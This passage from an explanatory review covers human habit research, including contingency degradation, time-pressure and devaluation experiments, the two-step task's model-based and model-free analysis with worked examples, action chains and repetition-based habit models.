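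*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments of this kind. In the first, 50 students saw a shape and could press a key once per second to earn coins. During training, they had a 60% chance of a reward in each second they pressed and no chance in the others. One shape appeared in 24 two-minute blocks over three days and another in only six. The experimenters then raised the chance of a reward without a press to 90% and left the chance with a press at 60%, so every press lowered the student's expected earnings.

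The students adjusted well, pressing in about 90% of the available seconds during training but, in the test, in only 38% for the heavily trained shape and 36% for the other. The data were about seven times more likely if training made no difference than if it produced habits. In the other two experiments, test pressing rates for the two shapes also differed by no more than two percentage points.

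A weakness of this test, which devaluation avoids, is that rewards keep arriving while it runs. Someone relying on cached values could learn within a two-minute block that waiting earns more. If a habit delayed this learning by only a few seconds, an average over the whole block might not show the delay. Continued pressing would also be hard to interpret. When Molinero and colleagues asked students whether pressing produced or prevented the coins, the answers during the test varied widely, so some who kept pressing may have believed that it still helped.

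Habits may also be hard to form in the laboratory. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* argues that everyday habits take weeks or months to form in familiar surroundings, while most experiments fit all the practice into a few sessions in an unfamiliar room. The paper presents a task intended to overcome such limits.

### Rushed responses

Another explanation for the failures is that people do form habits in the laboratory but have time to overrule them. Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues (2019), in *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*, tested this by controlling how long people had to prepare a response. Twenty-two participants learned which of four keys to press for each of four unfamiliar symbols, and practised for 4,000 trials over four days. The experimenters then swapped the correct keys for two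 of the symbols. With no time limit, participants showed no sign of a habit. They needed an average of 44 trials to master the new key assignments, compared with 40 when they had barely practised the original ones.

Next, participants heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key exactly on the fourth. The symbol appeared at an unpredictable moment up to 1.2 seconds before that tone. When it appeared less than about 0.3 seconds before, people could only guess. With 0.3 to 0.6 seconds, they often pressed the key that had been correct during practice, and with more time they increasingly pressed the new one. During the first 0.3 seconds in which accurate responses were possible, they pressed the old key 25 percentage points more often than they did after minimal practice. In the next 0.3 seconds the gap shrank to 7 points. Some of these errors remained even with 0.9 to 1.2 seconds to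 prepare. Every participant also did the minimal-practice version with different symbols, and half did it second, so familiarity with the task cannot explain the errors.

Hardwick and colleagues explain the timing as a race. When a person sees the symbol, the old response is ready first. The correct response takes longer to prepare and then replaces the old one. The person makes whichever response is ready when the fourth tone sounds. A model of this race fitted 17 of the 22 participants better than a model without a habit. After minimal practice, the model without a habit fitted 21 of the 22 better.

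Another 14 people practised for 20 days, or 20,000 trials. They pressed the old key more often when rushed, and they also took longer to learn the new rule without a time limit, averaging 76 trials. These results could reflect a stronger habit, but under the race model the habit could have been just as strong after four days as after twenty. Practice would have made the old response ready sooner, leaving a longer gap before the correct one could replace it.

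The experiment gives much better evidence than any of the devaluation studies that practice creates a habit in people, but it is a narrower kind of habit. No reward lost its value, and participants wanted to press the correct key throughout. Their errors show that a practised response can become ready before a newly learned rule has taken effect, but not that they would keep working for something they no longer wanted. The errors also don't show whether a cached value or repetition alone produced the habit, since participants had both repeated each response and benefited from it a thousand times. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (Wagner, Frölich and colleagues, 2026) has since applied time pressure to practised sequences of actions.

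### Time pressure with a worthless reward

If people normally overrule their habits, rushing them should make them fail the devaluation test too. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) checked this by giving two groups the same training and then different tests. Participants helped a character called Sam contact four organisations, two of which led to meeting people and two to seeing nature. For each organisation, they learned whether Sam should phone or cycle over. Everyone completed 1,440 trials over six sessions.

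In the devaluation group (29 people), Sam then became bored with either people or nature, and participants had to stop responding to the organisations that led to that subject. In the remapping group (28 people), two organisations changed how they wanted Sam to contact them, so participants had to switch responses. Both groups had to respond exactly when a tone sounded, with between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare.

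Remapping gave the same pattern as in the experiment by Hardwick and colleagues. People made the old response most often in the shortest time window, and the rate fell by 19 percentage points in the next window and by 28 in the longest. In the devaluation group, responses for the unwanted outcome instead rose by about 4 to 7 points with more time, though much of this rise came from two people who seemed to be doing the opposite of what the instructions said.

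People under time pressure often fail to respond at all, so raw counts can be misleading. In the shortest window, the devaluation group withheld about a fifth of their responses even when Sam still wanted the outcome. Rafei and colleagues therefore calculated a habit index. For devaluation, it is 1 minus the difference between the response rates for wanted and unwanted outcomes, so someone who responds on 80% of wanted trials and 20% of unwanted ones scores 1 − (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.4. The remapping index likewise compares correct responses to unchanged organisations with old responses to changed ones. A score of 0 means perfect adjustment, and 1 means none.

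| Time to prepare (seconds) | Habit index, remapping | Habit index, devaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.5 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.5–0.8 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| 0.8–1.1 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| 1.1–1.4 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

On this measure, more time helped in both tests, but far less in devaluation. Rafei and colleagues interpret the small drop there as a modest decrease in habit, but most of it came from better performance on trials with the outcome that Sam still wanted. With more time, people responded more often on those trials, while they withheld responses for the unwanted outcome at about the same rate in every window, roughly 81% to 84%. Time pressure therefore hardly increased responding for the worthless outcome.

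One reason may be that remapping requires people to respond on every trial, so they are likely to make the wrong response if it is ready first, whereas devaluation only requires them to hold back. Hardwick and colleagues had already suggested that people in devaluation tests might prepare the practised response and then not make it. A habit could then exist without affecting the number of responses.

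Participants' memory for the outcomes was a problem here too. They correctly matched outcomes to organisations on 93% of questions in the first session but only 79% before the final test. They corrected their mistakes before the test began, yet those who had remembered less still tended to adjust their behaviour less. Rafei and colleagues also didn't directly measure whether participants had accepted that the outcome was now worthless. The high devaluation scores, which barely change with time, may therefore partly reflect participants pursuing the wrong goal.

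Neither group included a condition with little training, so this comparison cannot show how many of the early errors came from practice. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* varied the amount of practice in a task where people chose between the arms of a maze and had to follow different plans in different contexts. It reports that longer training led to more habitual errors, even when the experimenters removed the steps before the final choice.

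## The two-step task

A devaluation experiment changes a reward once, after training, so each person takes only one short test. The two-step task changes the value of several options slightly on every trial and records hundreds of choices, which lets a researcher estimate how much each method contributes. Daw, Gershman and colleagues introduced the task in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), testing 17 healthy adults in a brain scanner.

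On each of 201 trials, participants first chose between two Tibetan characters, here called A and B. A led to one coloured screen, say pink, 70% of the time and to a blue one 30% of the time. B did the reverse. Each screen offered two more characters, and participants picked one and won either a coin or nothing. They had two seconds for each choice.

Each of the four characters on the coloured screens had its own chance of paying. After every trial the computer added a small random number to each chance (with a standard deviation of 0.025) and kept it between 25% and 75%, so a character that paid often early could become a poor choice later. Participants had to keep learning, and Daw and colleagues expected this to keep planning useful throughout the session. They found no shift toward habit over that time.

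Before the scan, the experimenters explained that the payoffs would change but the transitions would not. They also explained that each first character led mostly to one of the two screens, without saying which. Participants then practised for 50 trials with different characters.

### Why a rare transition separates the methods

Suppose all values start at 0.5, the learning rate α is 0.5, and the eligibility parameter λ is 1, so the final reward counts in full toward the first choice. A participant picks A, lands on the blue screen after a rare transition, picks a character there and wins 1.

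Model-free control credits the action she took. She won 0.5 more than she expected, so the cached value of A rises by half of that, to 0.75. The value of B stays at 0.50.

Model-based control credits the character on the blue screen, whose value rises to 0.75. She then works out again what each first choice is worth, using the best character on each screen:

A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

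A model-free learner should now pick A again, while a planner should switch to B, which usually leads to the blue screen. The student who found free samples on the way to the cafeteria was in the same situation. If the coin had come after a common transition, both methods would favour A, so the participant's next choice would not show which one she was using.

Trials without a coin work the other way round, with one complication. If she wins nothing on the blue screen after choosing A, the cached value of A falls to 0.25 and model-free control favours B. A planner thinks less of the blue screen and so leans toward A, but only if the disappointing character was the better of the two there. If the other character is just as good, as in this example, she can simply pick that one next time, and A and B remain equal. Over many trials, the two methods make these predictions:

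| Previous trial | Model-free control | Model-based control |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, coin | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rare transition, coin | Repeat | Switch |
| Common transition, no coin | Switch | Switch |
| Rare transition, no coin | Switch | Repeat |

### From two values to one choice

People may use both methods, so Daw and colleagues combined the two values for each first choice:

Q = w × Q(model-based) + (1 − w) × Q(model-free)

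The weighting parameter w runs from 0, for pure model-free control, to 1, for pure model-based control. If w is 0.39 in the example, A is worth 0.39 × 0.575 + 0.61 × 0.75 = 0.682 and B is worth 0.568, so she still leans toward A. B is worth more than A only if w is above about 0.71.

A second equation, called the softmax rule, turns the values into probabilities:

P(A) = exp(β × Q(A)) / [exp(β × Q(A)) + exp(β × Q(B))]

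The number β sets how closely choices follow the values. When β is 0, the person chooses at random, and when it is very high, she almost always takes the better option. With β = 5, close to the median in the experiment, she would pick A again 64% of the time. A pure model-free learner would do so 78% of the time and a pure planner 38% of the time. A single choice therefore cannot show which method someone used, so researchers look for the parameter settings that make a person's whole series of choices most probable.

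Because w is a share, it doesn't measure how strong either influence is. Someone whose choices respond to model-based value with a strength of 2 and to model-free value with a strength of 3 has a w of 0.4, and so does someone with strengths of 1 and 1.5, whose choices are much more random. A low w can mean weak planning or strong model-free control, so some later studies estimate the two strengths separately.

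### What the 17 people did

Participants' choices reflected both methods. They were more likely to repeat their first choice after winning a coin, regardless of the transition before it, as model-free control predicts (p < 0.00000001). But the effect of winning a coin also depended on the transition, as model-based control predicts (p < 0.00005). The transition alone made no difference, which is consistent with both methods. Participants also tended to repeat their first choice whatever had happened, which neither method explains.

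The pattern was less consistent across individuals. The effect of reward was reliable in 14 of the 17 participants and the interaction between reward and transition in 10, but only 7 clearly showed both.

In the fitted model, the median weights were 61% for model-free values and 39% for model-based values. The model-based weight was between 29% and 59% for the middle half of participants. The mixture explained the choices better than either method alone. When Daw and colleagues allowed different people to follow different models, they estimated that the mixture best described about 48% of the population, more than any other model. Pure model-free learning was next at 18%.

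In the brain scans, activity in the ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum, matched a blend of model-free and model-based predictions. The model-based share was larger in people with a higher w (r² = 0.28), so the signal and the choices seemed to reflect a similar mixture. The medial prefrontal cortex showed a weaker version of the same result. The striatal finding was the bigger surprise because activity there tends to follow reward prediction errors, which most researchers thought came from a separate model-free system. If they did, the signal should not have depended on whether a transition was common or rare, even in people whose choices took that difference into account.

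This was a problem for the theory, because a planner learns only transitions and immediate rewards and does not use errors in long-run value. Daw and colleagues suggested that the brain may use model-based predictions to train the model-free system, which would then store the results of planning, much as a Dyna learner does. They also warned that the scanner's signal mixes several kinds of activity and cannot be equated with dopamine.

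### Planning hardly pays

Participants in the original task had little reason to plan. In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) simulated a model-based planner and a model-free learner, each with the settings that brought it the most reward. The planner was rewarded on 55.7% of trials and the model-free learner on 55.8%, compared with 50% for choosing at random.

Suppose the best character on the pink screen pays 60% of the time and the best one on the blue screen pays 50%. Choosing A then wins on 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 57% of trials, and choosing B wins on 53%. Someone who always got the first choice right would win, on average, only four more coins in a hundred trials than someone who always got it wrong. In practice, nobody gets it right every time, because the chances of winning keep changing and a single coin is weak evidence about them.

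Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, repeated the simulation over a wide range of learning rates and degrees of randomness, and found that a higher w brought practically no extra reward under any of them. The task can still show which method people use, but a low w doesn't show that someone is bad at planning, since a good planner might sensibly not bother. When Kool and colleagues designed a version in which planning did earn more, people planned more without being told to.

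### Planners with the wrong map

The standard analysis assumes that a planner understands the task. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, asked what happens if that is false. A later post with almost the same title, *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, traces the question to one of their earlier experiments. Rewards had sometimes made participants less likely to repeat a choice, in a way that neither model-based nor model-free control could explain, and they concluded that participants had misunderstood the task.

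They therefore replaced the abstract instructions with a story about either a magic carpet or a spaceship, which gave a physical reason for the rare transitions, and kept the original probabilities. Forty-five people took part across the two versions. The median w was 0.76 with the carpet and 0.79 with the spaceship, compared with 0.39 in the original experiment and 0.27 among 206 people Kool and colleagues had tested on the abstract version. The interaction between reward and transition, which indicates planning, was about 5.9 times as large as in that group of 206. The full study followed in 2020.

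Feher da Silva and Hare also simulated planners with mistaken beliefs. One learned quickly after common transitions (α = 0.8) and slowly after rare ones (α = 0.2), as a person might if they treated rare transitions as glitches. If all values start at 0.5 again, a coin after A and a common transition makes this planner value A 0.16 more than B. A coin after A and a rare transition makes it value B only 0.04 more than A. Averaged over the two cases, a coin makes the planner more likely to repeat A, which the standard analysis counts as model-free control even though the planner has no cached value for A. Another simulated planner, which believed that one of the first characters brought bad luck on the next screen, also looked like a mixture of model-based and model-free control.

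A small effect of reward remained even with the story, but in the spaceship version it was about the same size whether the next trial opened with the same display or a different one with the same meaning. A cached value should belong to the specific display on which the person earned the reward, so this result favours misunderstanding as the cause. The comparison of weights is less secure because the two groups were small and the other data came from separate experiments, whose participants may have differed in more than their instructions.

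In 2023, Luna, Vadillo and Luque published a replication, *Model-free decision making resists improved instructions and is enhanced by stimulus-response associations*, which supports half of the conclusion. It confirmed that better instructions strengthen planning but still found a significant effect of reward. This effect was stronger when people could link each symbol to a fixed response, and there is no obvious reason why being able to do so would worsen their understanding of the task. The increase would be expected if part of the effect came from practised links between a symbol and a movement, which would make it closer to habit in the sense used in the devaluation experiments.

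### People who know nothing about the task

If fuller instructions produce planning, testing people without instructions should show how they choose when they don't start with a model of the task. In *Explicit knowledge of task structure is a primary determinant of human model-based action*, Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2022) gave a simplified task to 204 people, 95 of whom had obsessive-compulsive disorder or another mood or anxiety disorder, without explaining how it worked. Participants pressed a key to choose an upper or a lower circle. Each choice lit up a circle on one side, left or right, 80% of the time and on the other side 20% of the time. Participants then pressed another key and received a coin or nothing. One side gave a coin 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swapped every so often.

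The main results come from 67 healthy volunteers who did three sessions of 300 trials before receiving any explanation. In the first session, receiving a coin made people more likely to repeat their choice, starting from the first trials, while the kind of transition made no detectable difference. By the third session, statistical tests detected planning in only 10 of the 67.

Even in the first session, participants pressed the second key after about 399 milliseconds when the usual side lit up and 514 milliseconds when the other side did. They had begun to anticipate the transitions, at least in their movements, but didn't use them to choose. Lack of time doesn't seem to be the reason they didn't, since only 3 of 20 people planned by the third session in a slower version of the task.

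The experimenters then explained the task to 41 people who were not yet planning. In the next session, 21 of them planned, compared with 1 of 16 who had received no explanation. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder also planned more after an explanation.

Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues see this as evidence against the idea that people plan with mistaken models. The mistaken planners that Feher da Silva and Hare simulated still respond to transitions, while people in the first session did not. It also seems unlikely that everyone would, within a few trials, form a wrong model that imitated simple reinforcement. Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues also tested three kinds of mistaken planner, and all three fit people's choices less well than the standard models did.

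These arguments count against elaborate misunderstandings, but not against a very simple one. Someone who has not noticed that the side circles matter may believe only that choosing the upper circle has often led to reward lately. That belief is a one-step model of the task, and it leads to the same choices as a cached value. The experiment shows that uninformed people choose as though the middle step didn't exist, and that telling them about it changes this for about half of them. Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues accept that their results bear only indirectly on the original task, where participants do receive instructions.

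### Simple rules that look like planning

The opposite mistake is also possible, because someone who never looks ahead can produce a planner's pattern of choices. Akam and colleagues simulated a learner that treats the result of the last trial as a cue. It learns by trial and error to choose B after a coin on the blue screen and A after a coin on the pink screen. If it chooses A and a rare transition leads to the blue screen and a coin, it then switches to B, just as a planner would, without working out where B leads. Another simulated learner tracks which screen is currently the good one and makes a fixed choice for each case.

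Both rules take practice to learn, so they are a bigger concern with animals that train for weeks than with people who do 200 trials. Akam and colleagues think the rules could also explain a report that people's planning in the task becomes more automatic with long training.

The analysis can also show signs of planning where there is none. Akam and colleagues found this when they simulated a model-free learner in a simplified task where one screen gave a coin 80% of the time and the other 20%. Suppose the better screen is pink, which A usually leads to. While the learner favours A, it mostly sees common transitions with a coin and rare transitions without one. Its cached value for A is already much higher than for B, so it will probably choose A again whatever happens. When it chooses B, it mostly sees common transitions without a coin and rare transitions with one, and it is less likely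 to repeat that choice. Across all these trials, the learner therefore repeats its choice more often after common transitions with a coin and rare transitions without one, just as a planner would. Akam and colleagues confirmed that this false sign of planning disappears if the analysis also records whether each choice was the better one at the time.

The original design mostly avoids this problem because its payoffs stay closer together. But researchers often modify the task, and Feher da Silva and Hare showed in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (2018) that fairly small changes can make a purely model-free learner look model-based.

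### Choices that fit neither method

All of these analyses start with a list of possible methods and test which one fits. Kastner, Yokota and colleagues (2026), in *The choice-wide behavioral association study*, started with the choices instead. They used existing data from a large group of people who had done 200 trials of the task and answered questionnaires about psychiatric symptoms. They counted how often each person made every sequence of up to four choices, treating rewarded and unrewarded choices as different. Of the 408 sequences, 31 became more or less common as scores for compulsive behaviour and intrusive thoughts rose.

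In many of the sequences that became more common, a person chose A, made the common transition to the pink screen, won a coin, and then chose B. This was odd because both methods favour repeating A after such a trial.

The standard mixture model can produce such switches, since it allows for randomness and for differences in how much people tend to repeat their choices. But when Kastner and colleagues used it to simulate each participant, the simulated participants with higher scores also switched more after a common transition without a coin, unlike the real ones.

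In a more worrying simulation, the researchers gave everyone the same settings for planning and model-free control, and varied only how often people made the odd switch after a coin. When they fitted the standard model to these artificial choices, people with higher scores wrongly appeared to plan less. The link was statistically significant in 43 of 50 runs.

The individual correlations are small (0.12 for one of the typical sequences), and nobody yet knows why people switch in this way. Kastner and colleagues suggest that people are exploring, or that they want to choose both characters equally often. The original experiment still shows signs of planning and reinforcement on average, but a difference in estimated planning between two people may come from something outside the model. This matters for the many studies that use w to predict symptoms.

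### Later versions of the task

In most current versions, participants get more information about the task and planning earns them more. In *Dissecting the interplay of model-based control, impulsivity and compulsivity on self-control*, a 2026 study, participants chose a spaceship, which flew to one of two planets with 80% probability and to the other with 20%, and then chose an alien to trade with. They knew about these transitions and completed 500 trials. An alien could give up to five points or take away up to four, so a single result provided more information about its current value than receiving a coin or nothing would.

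Another version removes chance from the transitions. *When models matter* (Held, Lesage and colleagues, 2025) used two pairs of spaceships and offered one pair on each trial. In both pairs, one ship always flew to the first planet and the other always flew to the second. Suppose a participant takes a ship from one pair to the first planet and finds a generous alien there, and the next trial offers the other pair. A planner takes the ship that flies to the same planet. A model-free learner has learned nothing about that ship from the reward and has to learn its value separately. The task therefore measures planning by whether participants carry over what they learned from one pair to the other, and they no longer have to make sense of rare events. The study varied how often the pairs alternated, and participants who had trained with more alternation planned more later.

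Kool and colleagues simulated an earlier task with this structure and found that, even with chance removed, planners earned hardly any more under most settings. For planning to increase earnings noticeably, the payoffs have to change as well.

*The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, a 2021 study of mice, reversed the transition probabilities from time to time to block simple rules that imitate planning. A fixed rule such as "after a coin on blue, choose B" stops working because B may no longer lead to blue, while an animal that keeps its map of the task up to date can adjust. Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues also gave 42 healthy volunteers a version with reversals, but it was too complex for most of them. Explaining the task did not bring out planning as it had in the fixed version.

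Better statistics can address some of the remaining problems. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions*, a 2025 study of people with alcohol use disorder, combined a detailed story with the corrected analysis that accounts for which choice was better at the time. It still lists other possible strategies as a limitation, and it draws conclusions only about planning, on the grounds that the model-free part of the task does not match the usual definition of a habit.

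Healthy people do not always show model-based planning in the two-step task. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (2025) used a version with transition probabilities of 75% and 25%. The 20 healthy volunteers made the better first choice more often than chance, but the analysis found no evidence of model-based planning in them or in the patients with ventromedial prefrontal lesions. The patients' planning difficulties appeared only in a harder board game, in which they searched less far ahead.

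## What a habit stores: values, action chains or repetition

In the two-step task, winning a coin makes people more likely to repeat their first choice even after a rare transition, when a planner should switch. Daw and colleagues attributed this to cached values, but other kinds of memory could lead to much the same choices. The driver who turns left toward the closed bridge may have a high cached value for turning left. She may have decided at her front door to "drive to work" and now be following a stored series of turns without considering each one. Or she may turn left because she has done so several hundred times, whether or not the drive went well.

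| What the person stores | After the action earns nothing | When something unexpected appears halfway |
|---|---|---|
| A cached value for each action | The action becomes less likely | She compares the values of the actions available there |
| An action chain | A planner may value the whole chain less | She carries on with the next action in the chain |
| A record of repetition | The tendency to act becomes stronger | It depends on whether the record covers single actions or sequences |

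An editorial, *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* (2021), points out that habits and cached values both develop from what people have actively done. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (2024) objects that only cached values depend on reward from start to finish.

### Actions that run as one unit

Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, give the example of someone who decides to eat at a restaurant across the road. She chooses the restaurant by planning, and this starts a road-crossing habit: walk to the crossing, look left, cross. When the chain ends, she returns to planning and chooses from the menu. On this theory, a person plans by valuing a whole chain by where it leads and comparing it with other chains and with single actions. While a chain is running, she doesn't use what she sees along the way to choose the next step. The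 theory needs no cached values and no separate process to arbitrate between two systems at every step.

A planner who uses chains can look model-free in the two-step task. Suppose she presses left, reaches the less likely screen, presses right and wins. If she treats the two presses as one action, she learns that "left, right" leads to a win, and she presses left again on the next trial regardless of which screen came between the presses.

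Dezfouli and Balleine looked at the second choice to tell the two explanations apart. Fifteen people did 270 trials of a version of the task with the same two keys at both steps. The first press led to one of two slot machines, with the usual 70% and 30% probabilities, and the second press won money or nothing. The informative trials were those on which the machine differed from the one before. Someone who has just won with "left, right" on one machine may press left again and reach the other machine. Her cached values for the first machine don't help her choose a key on the second, but if she is running a chain, she should tend to press right again, and quickly.

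After a win, people who repeated the first press also tended to repeat the second, even though they were facing a different machine. Winning didn't make them more likely to repeat the second press overall, so they had not simply carried over the value of a key from one machine to the other. They also made the second press faster when it completed the winning pair than when it broke the pair. This difference did not appear after trials without a win, which suggests that changing keys isn't slow in itself. In a further analysis, people tended to repeat the second press only if they had won, had repeated the first press, and made the second in less than about 0.44 seconds.

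The best model with chains described 12 of the 15 people better than the best model with cached values, although the improvement in overall fit was small (a pseudo-r² of 0.30 compared with 0.28). Dezfouli and Balleine acknowledge that a model-free system might work alongside the chains, or might supply the value of each chain, but they argue that the results require neither. The theory fits the original two-step task less well. The symbols in that task swapped sides from trial to trial, so nobody could have learned a fixed pair of movements, yet people still repeated rewarded first choices. Chains can explain this only if choosing a symbol counts as an action, whichever hand makes the choice.

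### Finding chains and cached values in the same people

In both of these versions, every trial ended with either a win or nothing, so a person finishing a chain would know whether she had won but not necessarily which screen she had passed through. Morris and Cushman (2019) pointed out in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* that chains imitate cached values only when the end of the trial doesn't reveal the route. If it does, a planner can work out that she reached the screen by a rare transition and that the other first choice would be more likely to take her back to it.

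They therefore replaced wins and losses with points from −5 to 5 and gave each of the four possible endings its own screen, with a picture of the last choice. In simulations of this kind of task, the reward no longer made planners with chains repeat their first choice regardless of the transition, but it still had this effect on the 96 people in the analysis. The same people also showed the signs of chains in their second choices and response times.

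The fitted models gave weaker support for chains. A model with both chains and cached values had a 60% probability of being the most common one among the participants, compared with 40% for a model with cached values but no chains and 0% for pure planning with chains.

Morris and Cushman's second experiment, with 197 people in the analysis, tested whether pure planning could explain the results if people credited the points to the whole chain and ignored the final screen. Each first choice now led to its own usual screen 80% of the time and to a shared red screen, where both options paid the same, 20% of the time. A planner should ignore results on the red screen because they don't help determine which first choice is better. But people were more likely to repeat their first choice after a good result there.

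However, the signs of chains appeared only after the usual transitions, not after the red screen. If people had been crediting whole chains with whatever followed them, these signs should have appeared in both cases. People seem to have chosen their chains by planning, while something like a cached value influenced their single choices.

This result depends on people believing that both first choices were equally likely to lead to the red screen. Someone who thought the left option led there more often would have a good reason to choose it again. Morris and Cushman asked at the end whether this was true and whether the two red options paid the same, and excluded 84 people who answered no to either question. Excluding them removes the obvious misunderstandings, though a yes-or-no question after the task may miss some.

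### Practised sequences under time pressure

A daily drive to work is longer and more repetitive than a chain of two key presses that changes from trial to trial. Wagner and colleagues had 60 people practise a longer sequence over two days, in 14 blocks of 480 trials. On each trial, a target appeared in one of four boxes, and participants had 600 milliseconds to press the matching key. In half of the blocks, the targets repeated the same sequence of twelve positions, but nobody had told the participants this. In the other blocks, the order was random.

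On 15% of trials, participants could choose between two targets. One key earned a point 80% of the time and the other 20%, and participants knew which positions were more likely to earn a point. In the repeating blocks, one of the two targets was always the next in the sequence, so the practised key was sometimes the better choice and sometimes the worse one.

Practice made people about 10 milliseconds faster and slightly more accurate on ordinary trials. When two targets appeared, they chose the more rewarding key about 85% of the time overall. Compared with random blocks, they chose it more often when it was also the practised key and less often when the practised key was the less rewarding one. Frölich, Esmeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure*, had found the same bias in 100 people with an earlier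 version of the task. The bias was stronger in those who had learned the sequence better.

The models that best explained the choices in the newer study counted past sequences. If a participant has pressed the second key and then the fourth 100 times, and pressed the first key next on 80 of those occasions, the model gives the first key a strength of 0.8 whenever that pair comes up again. Models that didn't count sequences fitted the choices clearly worse. For 30 of the 60 participants, there was also substantial evidence that past sequences had less influence when they favoured the less rewarding key, which suggests that many people can hold back a practised response within a fraction of a second. For 7 participants, the evidence favoured a constant influence.

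Wagner and colleagues conclude that people learn such habits through repetition alone, but their comparison of models cannot show this. The losing models stored one value for each key and did not track the order in which people pressed the keys. None of the models stored a value for each sequence. Participants also earned points as they practised, so reward may have helped them learn the sequence. The results do show that memory for the order of key presses biases choices.

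### Habits without values

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig had already turned Thorndike's law of exercise into a formal theory of habit in *Habits without values* (2019). *Signatures of Perseveration and Heuristic-Based Directed Exploration*, a 2025 study of the two-step task, writes the strength of such a habit in this form:

H ← H + α × (c − H)

H is the strength of the habit, and c is 1 if the person has just taken the action and 0 otherwise. The equation has the same structure as the update of a cached value, but it uses the choice instead of the reward.

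Suppose the man who walks to the café each morning starts with a habit strength, H, of 0, and α is 0.1. After 20 walks, H is about 0.88. If the café then closes, his first wasted walk would lower a cached value, but it raises H to 0.89. The habit weakens only when he does something else. If he stays at home for the next 20 mornings, H falls to about 0.11.

A person with only this rule would tend to repeat whatever they happened to do first, so the theory adds a goal-directed system that takes rewards into account. This system leads the man to the café while the coffee is good, and he develops a habit of going there, even though the habit contains no information about coffee. The habit will also survive if he loses his taste for coffee, as in outcome devaluation.

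The theory does not easily explain why longer training made so little difference in most devaluation experiments with people, unless the participants were overruling their habits.

Legler, Cuevas Rivera and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task*, looked for a direct effect of repetition in 70 people. Participants had six seconds to move a character four steps across a grid, collecting points to try to match a target total that changed from trial to trial. The screen highlighted a default route, which was among the best available on about 44% of trials, but people took it on 54%. A model that combined reward seeking with a count of how often the person had used each route explained their choices better than a model with reward seeking alone, or one with a fixed preference for the default.

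The behavioural data alone provide weaker evidence. Use of the default rose only from 53% in the first half of the experiment to 55% in the second, which was not statistically significant. The evidence for a growing bias therefore comes mainly from the model, and the estimated strength of the bias ranged from almost zero in some people to very strong in others.

### Six pictures and three keys

Stronger evidence for learning without values comes from people's mistakes. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, analysed seven datasets with 594 people in total, including children as young as eight and people with schizophrenia. In each block, participants learned which of three keys went with each of several pictures. Each picture appeared 10 to 15 times, and participants found out after each press whether it was correct.

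The number of pictures varied from two to six. People were soon almost perfect with two pictures but improved gradually with six. The usual explanation, which Collins had helped to develop, was that people rely on working memory when there are few pictures, and increasingly on slow model-free learning as the number grows. Working memory can learn from a single trial, but it holds only a few items and loses them quickly.

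Collins tested this explanation by comparing the two wrong keys for each picture. Suppose the third key is correct for the cow, and a participant has already pressed the first key twice. If she makes another mistake, she should be more likely to press the second key, because two failures should have lowered the cached value of the first. People did avoid their earlier errors when there were only a few pictures. With six, they seemed to have stopped learning from errors in four of the five datasets that included sets of that size. In two datasets, when people made a mistake with a large set late in learning, they tended to repeat the one they had already made more often.

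More guessing with larger sets can't explain this, because enough guessing to hide the effect of past errors would also have made people much less accurate than they were. Collins also couldn't reproduce the pattern by combining working memory with a model-free learner. Even when the learner ignored errors completely, the simulations avoided past errors more than people did, because working memory still helps a little with six pictures. Some other process must therefore have made people more likely to repeat their mistakes.

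The best model in all six datasets with reliable feedback therefore had a slow component that treats "incorrect" exactly like "correct". Each time a participant presses a key for the cow, this component strengthens a lasting link between the cow and that key. Working memory does use the feedback, but it soon forgets. A model of this kind was also best in the seventh dataset, in which 34 people received misleading feedback on 8% or 23% of trials, depending on the block.

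People can learn the right answers this way because working memory guides their choices. The first time the cow appears, the participant may press the wrong key and strengthen the wrong link. If she remembers the result when the cow comes back, she tries another key. Once she finds the right one, she presses it again whenever she remembers that it worked, and each press strengthens the right link. Eventually the association favours the correct key even when she has forgotten the feedback.

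Collins simulated the same process with two options that were rewarded with different probabilities. The association alone performed at chance. When working memory contributed half of the choice, the association came to favour the better option, and more strongly the more often that option was rewarded, much as a model-free learner would. A task with only two options also hides the difference between this process and model-free learning, because with only one wrong answer, researchers can't check which error people repeat. Many experiments that seemed to measure cached values may instead have measured this mixture of association and working memory.

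Collins found no sign of standard model-free learning in these data but does not rule it out. A model with all three components (working memory, association and cached values) could also reproduce the pattern of errors, although it fitted worse. Other forms of reinforcement learning that Collins did not test might also reproduce it. In earlier studies, people learned in similar tasks and later chose between the same items without feedback, when working memory could no longer help. Their choices agreed with standard accounts of reinforcement learning. Brain signals that resemble reward prediction errors also need an explanation.

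The association resembles a habit in that it grows with repetition, regardless of results. However, people learned each set of pictures within a few minutes, and the experiments did not include a devaluation test.

### Richer memories of reward

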